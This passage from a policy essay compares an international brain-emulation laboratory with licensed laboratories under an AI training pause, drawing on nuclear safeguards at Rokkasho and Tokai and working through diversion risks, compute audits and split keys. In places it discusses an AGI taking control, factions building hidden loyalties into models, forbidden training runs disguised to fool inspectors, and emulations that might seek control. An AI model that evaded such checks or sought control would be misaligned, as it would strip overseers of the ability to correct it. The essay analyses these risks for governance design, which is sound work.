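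A faction of the staff could take control of the research programme. One reader of the forum version argued that this had happened in nuclear fusion, where supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, won most government funding for about half a century and crowded out alternatives. Another thought fusion had simply needed better magnets and electronics. A faction with political aims could do more harm by building hidden loyalties into a model, which might take only a few people with the right access.

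Finally, the AGI itself might take control, which worries many supporters of a pause. Even an obedient AGI could make its owners too powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might use it to develop superintelligence, gain an overwhelming military and economic advantage, and become a world government in practice. The project's board would then hold powers that no treaty was meant to give it.

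### Who would notice, and who could resist?

A monopoly makes capture harder to detect because the one laboratory employs most of the people who would recognise it. When Eon announced its uploaded fly, researchers outside the company explained what the demonstration had left out. If the only laboratory allowed to emulate human brains made a misleading claim about an emulation, few outsiders would have the training to challenge it and none would have comparable equipment. Independent laboratories working on flies and mice could supply some critics, if the treaty allowed them to stay open.

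Supporters of international projects reply that private laboratories have weaker checks. Scher and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with very little public oversight. A multinational laboratory would have directors from several governments and inspectors living on site. If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers unregulated companies, but a weaker one to anyone who prefers licensed laboratories, which could also have resident inspectors, as well as rivals able to judge their work.

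Noticing capture is only useful if somebody can still reverse it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a powerful AGI project from ignoring its checks and balances. An early emulation laboratory would be much less powerful. Its computer might run only one emulation at human speed, which would give a captor one very expensive extra worker. The other members would still have their armies, their scientists and most of the world's chips. They would have time to respond, unless the captor used the laboratory's computer for forbidden AI training or escaped with a learning rule that worked on far less hardware.

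### The danger of an exemption

Some supporters of a limit on AI training object to exempting any laboratory. The limit exists because nobody, whether a company, an army or an international consortium, knows how to build more capable AI safely. Guards and a multinational staff would not make it safe to exceed the limit if doing so might be disastrous. If it were safe, governments would want to exceed the limit for their own important projects. These supporters also think the public could more easily accept a ban without exceptions than one that allowed only a favoured group to do the dangerous work.

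Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC begin with systems no more capable than existing ones, and stop if it cannot prove them safe. That order is sensible, but it depends on the staff being willing to stop. They also recognise that safety research could be dangerous. If the consortium found a way to match today's abilities with a much smaller model, and the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful.

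The objection is weaker against emulation, because supporters of a pause would permit emulation on the grounds that it is safer than AI. But it applies fully to some by-products of the research. A learning rule that would make AI dangerous would still do so if an international laboratory discovered it. An exemption for emulation should therefore list particular tasks, such as scanning tissue and running approved models, and the ordinary limits on AI should apply to everything else the staff do.

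### Inspectors before a joint laboratory

"CERN for AI" is a popular phrase with no settled meaning. At least 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects have used it, some for a centre that tests AI models and others for a publicly funded competitor to American companies. In Europe, where the idea has the most political support, many backers want to rely less on foreign technology. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of mid-sized powers for this purpose. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Their partnership would add another developer of advanced AI instead of replacing the existing ones.

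This leads some AI safety advocates to regard a joint laboratory as a distraction. They think governments might fund a laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but that this would do little for safety. Merging all the companies during a pause might do a great deal, but they consider it unrealistic. They would rather have a treaty with clear prohibitions, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their view, what is mainly lacking is enforcement and political will, which another research centre would not provide.

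Public positions in 2026 are closer to this view than to MAGIC. At a summit in India in February, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a body like the atomic agency, and the head of Anthropic called for enforceable limits. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said there should be a red line in AI development. In June, President Trump signed an order under which the National Security Agency will define a threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities. None of this commits a government to accepting international inspection, let alone giving up its own projects.

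Precedents also suggest that rules can come before large institutions. The European Union passed its AI Act before officials had defined every technical threshold, and created an office to oversee it afterwards. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions, while still competing in weapons. They could develop inspection methods together without sharing a weapons laboratory. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that a project open to investors worldwide, under rules set by a government, would be easier to arrange than a joint project modelled on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close.

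With emulation, there should be time to start with inspectors, since Schons doesn't expect a human emulation before the late 2040s. They could begin by registering chips, specialists and large microscope orders. But if governments built national laboratories in the meantime, they might refuse to merge them later. A treaty could prevent this by starting with an empty closed list, which would make human-scale emulation unlawful everywhere until the members agreed on a host. The inspectors could gain experience before that decision.

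### When the product is a person who can be copied

An emulation of a particular person, and every copy of it, might have that person's knowledge, habits and loyalties. The choice of donor would therefore matter politically. If one government supplied the donor, the others might fear that each copy would favour that country. Donors would have to consent before they died, and inspectors could question them then, but a mistake about one donor would be repeated in every copy. The members could reduce this danger by using donors from several countries and drawing lots among suitable volunteers. A generic emulation, of the kind Schons expects first, would have no single donor, but someone would still have to choose which brains went into it.

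Whoever held the file and a large enough computer could run copies of the emulation and pause them, alter them or return them to an earlier state. If an emulation refused to help with forbidden work, a captor could restart it from the same moment and try a different argument each time until one succeeded. Divided keys would make this harder. The computer would also need a tamper-proof record of every start, copy and reset, because an emulation that had been reset could not remember what had happened to it.

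An early laboratory would have too little computing power for emulated staff to dominate it. Abecassis and colleagues report that the United States, China and the other G7 countries had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity in October 2025. At 20,000 chips per emulation, that capacity could run only about 70 emulations at human speed. But if better software reduced the requirement to 200 chips, a laboratory with 20,000 chips could run 100 emulations. They might outnumber its senior scientists, and if they were copies of one person, their agreement should count for little more than one person's opinion.

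Forethought recommends fixed voting shares for countries in an AGI project, partly because a country could otherwise gain power by multiplying its digital citizens. An emulation laboratory would need a similar rule, so that copying emulations could not change the balance of votes or who controls the keys. It could also limit the number of copies by limiting the computer's memory, which inspectors can measure more easily than they can count running minds.

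These limits would protect the members, but would leave the emulations with no say in how people used them. If the emulations had interests, this would seriously wrong them and might also give them a reason to seek control. The laboratory could let them complain directly to inspectors. They might also be useful witnesses if someone captured the laboratory, provided that the inspectors could check the record and confirm that nobody had reset them before the interview.

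## One emulation laboratory compared with licensed laboratories

A fair comparison needs two complete designs that do the same work. No government has proposed either in detail, so the designs here are illustrative. Each could scan a human brain in four years and run a human emulation at full speed. Under each, human emulation would be unlawful outside a closed list of sites.

### Two designs

| | Single laboratory | Twelve licensed laboratories |
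|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,500 at one site, with at most a fifth from any one country | 1,800 in twelve countries, about 150 at each laboratory |
| Scanning | 4,000 microscopes | 1,000 microscopes at each of four laboratories |
| AI chips, mainly for tracing | 6,000 | 500 at each laboratory |
| Emulation computers | One, with 20,000 processors | Two, each with 20,000 processors, in rival states |
| Data | Everything stays on site except what inspectors release | Laboratories send each other finished maps on sealed drives, which inspectors log |
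| Inspection | Four inspectors on site every day | Four a day at each emulation computer, and short-notice visits to the other ten laboratories |
| Expulsion | A two-thirds vote removes a member's staff and cancels its keys | Inspectors can lock a laboratory's chips for 14 days, and a two-thirds vote closes it |

The licensed laboratories need 300 more people than the single laboratory because each has its own managers, engineers and guards. They have a second emulation computer so that rival teams can check each other's models. Both designs run emulations on processors that are poor at AI training, so even 20,000 of them would need at least nine days to reach the draft pause agreement's training limit. The single laboratory also has 6,000 AI chips, which are faster and could reach the limit in 47 hours. A licensed laboratory's 500 AI chips would need 23 days.

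Nuclear inspections give a rough idea of the effort involved. A presentation to the Tokyo Disarmament Forum (2011) estimated that continuous inspection of a large Japanese plutonium plant takes about 1,200 person-days a year, while short-notice visits to a similar plant would take about 200. An emulation computer would run all year, so keeping four inspectors there each day would take 1,460 person-days. The licensed design would need about 4,900, more than three times as many.

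The extra cost is affordable. The Nuclear Material Control Center, which carries out most of Japan's own nuclear inspections, has 160 staff, including 30 inspectors, and a yearly budget of $30 million, according to its *Human and Financial Resources*. Even four times that budget would be small compared with the tens of billions of dollars a human emulation might cost.

Expulsion has different effects in the two designs. If an ordinary member of the single laboratory cheats, its scientists are sent home and lose access to the equipment. If the host cheats, the other members can only withhold the codes that the chips need to run. Any government expelled from the licensed scheme would still have equipment on its territory, but ten of the twelve governments would have only 500 AI chips and no emulation computer.

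### If each laboratory has a 1% chance of diversion

Suppose each of the twelve laboratories has a 1% chance each year of a diversion that inspectors miss. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one missed diversion in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11.4%. A single laboratory would therefore make a missed diversion less likely only if its own yearly chance were below 11.4%.

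These risks build up over a long pause. Over 25 years, twelve licensed laboratories, each with a 1% yearly chance of an undetected diversion, would have a 95% chance of at least one. A single laboratory with the same yearly risk would have a 22% chance. To keep the total risk over 25 years below 10%, the single laboratory would need a yearly risk of about 0.4%, while each of the twelve would need one of about 0.035%.

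The single laboratory would probably have a higher chance than one small laboratory, because it would employ ten times as many people. Forethought points out that some openings for an attacker increase with the number of projects, and others with the number of people and buildings. If the danger comes from individual employees, the single laboratory's yearly chance is about 9.6%, only slightly lower than that of the twelve licensed laboratories together. If it comes from host governments or badly run computer systems, the single laboratory has one of each instead of twelve.

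The 11.4% also depends on how similar and how independent the laboratories are.

| Assumption about the twelve laboratories | Years with at least one undetected diversion |
|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 11.4% |
| 0.1% each, independent | 1.2% |
| 0.5% at eleven and 10% at one | 14.8% |
| 1% each, about half of it from a flaw that affects all twelve | 6.3% |
| 1% each, all of it from a flaw that affects all twelve | 1.0% |

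One badly run laboratory can contribute most of the risk, so an inspectorate would reduce risk more by closing the worst of its twelve licensed laboratories than by slightly improving the other eleven. A shared flaw, such as a bug in the inspectors' monitoring software, makes the laboratories fail together, so diversions happen in fewer years, but in those years all twelve laboratories fail. Using two kinds of monitoring equipment would make it less likely that all twelve fail at once.

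The harm from a breach matters as well as its frequency. A leaked learning rule is as dangerous from one laboratory as from twelve. If all twelve licensed laboratories know the rule and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the single laboratory is safer whenever its own yearly chance is below 11.4%. The comparison is much less favourable to the single laboratory for a complete human brain map. Under the licensed design, each scanning laboratory has only a quarter of the map, and only the two laboratories with emulation computers have all of it. With the same 1% chance at each, a complete map would leak in about 2% of years, so the single laboratory would be safer only if its yearly chance were below that.

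Putting all the work in one laboratory therefore helps most with learning rules, provided that scientists at licensed laboratories would otherwise share them. It would also harm the science most in that area.

### Plutonium accounting at Rokkasho

Supporters of a single laboratory assume that inspectors can check one large site more reliably than several small ones. A good test of that assumption is the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, which is designed to dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium. At full capacity it would process 800 tonnes of fuel a year and produce about 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or 6.6 tonnes by an industry estimate that SRS Watch (2023) cites. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so a year's output would be enough for 800 to 1,000 bombs.

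Inspectors check such a plant by starting with the amount of plutonium in stock at the beginning of the year, adding what came in, subtracting what went out and comparing the result with the stock at the end. But plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and every measurement has some error. At a plant this large, a 1% error amounts to roughly 70 or 80 kilograms.

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives 246 kilograms, more than 30 bombs' worth, as the smallest loss that a yearly audit could reliably detect. The figure comes from a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes.

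1. A 1% error on 7.5 tonnes is about 75 kilograms.
2. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors have to ignore any apparent loss below about 123 kilograms.
3. For a real loss to exceed that threshold 95% of the time, it has to be twice as large, or 246 kilograms.

On the same assumptions, stealing enough plutonium for one bomb would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

The IAEA knew about this problem from the start and added other checks, which *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes. Planning for them began in 1987. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, about 70 surveillance cameras and an on-site laboratory for testing samples. Its sampling system could not take enough samples at once for a monthly check of the plutonium in process, so inspectors planned smaller checks about every ten days. Frequent checks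 make a sudden theft easier to notice, but a slow one would still be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

The IAEA shared some instruments with the operator and the Japanese government to save money and space, but then had to spend more to make sure nobody could tamper with them. Inspectors also spent a great deal of time reviewing camera footage. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that the most valuable resource was still a well-trained inspector in the building.

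Rokkasho and two other reprocessing sites also take up a large share of Japan's inspection effort. In 2025, national inspectors spent 717 of their 1,954 person-days (37%) at these three sites, out of 127 they visited, according to the country's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Rokkasho was still under construction and another of the three was closing down. In 2010 the share was 44%, based on figures in Suehiro (2011), *Japan’s Activities for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*. Rokkasho has yet to enter commercial service, so nobody knows how well its monitoring will work at full capacity.

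Small thefts are easier to detect at smaller plants. A German plant at Karlsruhe, which closed in 1990, produced about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year. With the same 1% error, a yearly audit there could reliably detect a loss of about 10 kilograms. Ehinger and Johnson add that inspectors found it easier to learn their way around and to recognise anything unusual. But small plants need more inspectors for the same output. Japan's Tokai plant had an eighth of Rokkasho's capacity but needed three inspectors a day when running, compared with Rokkasho's four.

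A large plant is thus cheaper to inspect per tonne of fuel, but far more plutonium can go missing from it undetected. Dividing Rokkasho's work among twelve plants would lower the smallest reliably detectable loss to about 20 kilograms at each. It would also produce more false alarms: if each plant had a 5% chance of one each year, there would be at least one in 46% of years. A government that controlled all twelve plants could also take a little from each, so the comparison favours small plants only if different governments control them.

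### When the figures do not add up

Inspectors also need to be able to act on a discrepancy. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a fuel factory at Tokai where unaccounted-for plutonium had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to open the equipment and measure what was inside, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment then cost $100 million and took two years.

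At the nearby Tokai reprocessing plant, 206 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 2003, after 25 years of operation. Japan later explained all but 59 kilograms. In Britain, a broken pipe at the Thorp plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium for eight months before the accounting staff noticed. No one found evidence of theft in either case, but such slow accounting could have helped a thief.

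These delays are an argument for more than one emulation laboratory. If inspectors found something odd at the only laboratory, suspending its work would halt the whole field, so the members would have a strong reason to accept a weak explanation. Closing one of twelve laboratories for a month would disrupt much less research, though an international inspectorate might still hesitate to accuse a powerful host.

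### The same problem with chips and data

A training run at the agreed limit is the equivalent of a bomb's worth of plutonium. The single laboratory's 6,000 AI chips could perform about 188 such runs in a year, so one run would use only 0.5% of their capacity. If inspectors could account for the chips' time with a 1% error, then by Miller's method they could reliably detect a diversion only if it amounted to at least about six runs. The threshold would be about half a run at a licensed laboratory with 500 chips.

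The emulation computers are less of a problem. Their 20,000 processors could perform at most about 40 runs a year, so the threshold would be 1.3 runs. Choosing hardware that is poorly suited to AI training helps inspectors here as much as a considerable improvement in accounting would.

A run at the limit would not necessarily produce the best AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. The single laboratory's AI chips could do that much computation in about eight days.

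Computing is much easier to verify than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can repeat a calculation. Suppose a tamper-proof log divides the year's work on the 6,000 chips into 100,000 equal blocks, and inspectors pick 500 at random and run them again. A training run at the limit would occupy about 530 blocks, so the inspectors would have a 93% chance of picking at least one of them. The checks would occupy only about 30 chips for the year. On a smaller cluster, the same sampling would be more likely to include part of such a run, because the run would fill more of the log.

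The calculation assumes that an inspector who sees part of a forbidden run will recognise it. If a run disguised as neuron tracing fooled inspectors nine times out of ten, the chance of catching it would drop to 23%. The inspectors' knowledge of machine learning, rather than their equipment, would then limit detection. A single laboratory could bring the best inspectors together, but they would have to inspect a larger and more varied programme.

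Data is harder to account for, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors can only watch what leaves the laboratory. If the single laboratory had one outgoing connection limited to 100 megabits per second, a thief would need more than seven years to send out a three-petabyte map of a human brain. Physically carrying the map out would take a hundred 30-terabyte drives, which guards could search for.

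Licensed laboratories would have to move data. If they exchanged all the images from a human scan, they would ship about 330,000 drives even after compression, or some 230 a day for four years. A hundred stolen drives would be 0.03% of the total. The licensed design therefore has each scanning laboratory trace its own images and send only the finished map. The laboratories would still have to share small overlapping regions to join neurons that cross from one part of the brain to another.

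A scientist could memorise a learning rule a few pages long under either arrangement. A single laboratory would protect brain maps better than licensed laboratories would, but its only protection for the learning rule is that fewer people would know it.

National secrecy could also hinder inspections of licensed laboratories. Kuperman and colleagues recall that in 2004 Brazil hid much of the equipment at its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and covers, saying it wanted to protect commercial secrets. Inspectors gained access only after months of negotiation. Before a laboratory receives any chips, its licence should therefore state what inspectors may see.

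### Looking for hidden sites

Both designs make unlisted work unlawful, but a single laboratory would make clandestine sites easier to find because no licensed laboratory elsewhere could serve as cover. An order for 200 advanced microscopes anywhere outside the host state would need an explanation at once.

If laboratories were licensed, inspectors would have to visit the buyer and check the equipment's serial numbers against a register, which might take a few days. This delay matters little for microscopes, since scanning a human brain requires thousands of them for years. It matters more for AI chips, but the draft pause agreement would have governments register those anyway.

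People are harder to check, because a scientist at a licensed laboratory could spend part of the week at a hidden site and colleagues might not find the absences suspicious. This would be harder for staff living at an international laboratory, especially those from distant countries. It may be the best argument for a single laboratory during the first few years, while the field is small.

However, the single laboratory would leave out more qualified people. Suppose the field has grown to 2,000 specialists who could do any of the jobs. The single laboratory would employ 1,500 and leave out 500, while the licensed laboratories would leave out 200. If 1% of those left out were willing to join a secret programme each year, it could recruit five people annually under the single laboratory and two under licences. Five people with ordinary equipment could start work on learning rules, but not on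 scanning a human brain.

Excluding a state is more serious than excluding individuals, because a state can provide the money, buildings and secrecy for an illegal laboratory. A government that lost a vote about the only laboratory would have no lawful way to continue its emulation work, whereas a government with its own licensed laboratory would risk losing it by cheating.

Inspectors should also avoid treating success at declared sites as evidence about hidden ones. Kuperman and colleagues criticise the IAEA for sometimes relaxing its checks at declared plants once it has concluded that a country has no secret ones. By 2010 the agency had done this in some form in 47 countries. Lyman notes that its head of safeguards had conceded that its powers were not enough to discover every undeclared activity. For nuclear weapons, thorough checks at declared plants still help, because a hidden plant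 may need material from one. Checks at declared emulation laboratories may help less, because a hidden search for learning rules may need only an idea from one.

### Licensed research with one emulation computer

One compromise is to license scanning, tracing and the search for learning rules, but allow only one international site to run human emulations. This would keep several teams working on the uncertain science and put the resident inspectors at the most powerful computer. It would require about 3,700 person-days of inspection a year, roughly midway between the other two designs.

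*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed licensing small research reactors because even a dozen or more in one country would have produced too little material for a bomb. It also raised, but did not settle, the question of how an international authority could take back work it had left to national laboratories if new discoveries showed that work to be dangerous. Licensed emulation laboratories would pose the same problem. If one found a learning rule that worked on 16 chips, its scientists would still know the rule after the laboratory closed.

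The host could still seize the computer, but most of the specialists and all the scanners would be elsewhere. The other members could build another computer and continue the work if they had kept copies of the maps and models.

### One operator in rival states

A single operator could instead run three full sites, for example in the United States, China and a third country. Each would have foreign staff and inspectors, and if one site were lost, the other two would keep operating. If each site had a 1% chance of an undetected diversion per year, the chance of at least one across the three would be about 3% per year.

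Two extra emulation computers would cost about $1.25 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, which a programme costing tens of billions could afford. The larger objection is that a single management would still choose the research at all three sites, as happened across the Human Brain Project's scattered laboratories. If the treaty collapsed, the two strongest AI powers would each have a large computer and a trained staff.

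The operator could avoid that with specialised sites, scanning brains in one country, studying learning in another and running emulations in a third. But the three hosts would not depend on one another equally, because the host with the brain scanner would need a computer to use it for AI, while the host with the computer could manage without the scanner. The emulation computer would have to go to the country that the others trusted most, or to one with little ability to exploit it.

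### Splitting the keys

Any of these designs could encrypt brain maps and models and divide the keys among members. Suppose seven members hold keys and any five can unlock the data. If each has an independent 5% chance of joining a plot to misuse the data, five or more would join about six times in a million. If each has a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request, three or more would refuse, and so block the request, 2.6% of the time. Requiring all seven keys would make a plot even less likely, but members would block 52% of legitimate requests.

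Alliances weaken this protection. If three of the seven always act together, the chance of a successful plot rises more than a hundredfold, to about 7 in 10,000, and the chance of a blocked request rises to about 10%. The keys should therefore go to members that are unlikely to take the same side, even if this makes ordinary decisions slower.

Split keys protect stored data much better than data in use. An emulation has to be readable inside the computer that runs it, so an engineer with access to the working memory might copy it without any keys. Keys to the data also wouldn't prevent a host from using seized chips for AI training. Preventing that would require a separate lock in the chips.

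### Scoring the designs

The scores below are rough judgements and run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). "Split data" means the twelve licensed laboratories with divided keys. "One computer" means licensed research with a single site for running human emulations. "Three sites" means one operator with full sites in three countries.

The scores for each stage combine how well inspectors could check the work with how well the scientists could do it.

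| Stage | Single laboratory | Twelve licences | Split data | One computer | Three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving tissue | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Scanning | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Tracing | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Finding the rules | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Modelling small animals | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Running a human emulation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The single laboratory scores well where the work needs large equipment and poorly where it needs many independent experiments. The scores for finding the rules are based on the assumption that brain research adds only slightly to AI. Someone who shares the critics' fears would raise the single laboratory's score to 4 and lower those of the three licensed designs to 1 or 2, because they would consider secrecy more important than variety. They would also want animal research under the same control.

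| Protection against | Single laboratory | Twelve licences | Split data | One computer | Three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion at declared sites | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Clandestine sites | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Theft by insiders | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Seizure by a host | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Capture by managers or a faction | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Narrow or slow science | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
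| Resentment among those left out | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

When all rows are weighted equally, the single laboratory has the lowest total in this table, 16, and licences with split data have the highest, 23. The single laboratory leads only on verification, which is the diversion and clandestine sites rows combined. It would rank first overall if each of those two rows counted more than six times as much as any other row.

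That result is sensitive to one uncertain score. If a single laboratory made clandestine sites much easier to find, and so scored 4 instead of 3, the verification rows would need only a little more than three times the weight of the others. A government that regards one hidden success as a catastrophe might well accept that weighting. But it would first need evidence that putting the lawful work in one place exposes the unlawful work, and the Syrian and Soviet cases provide little.
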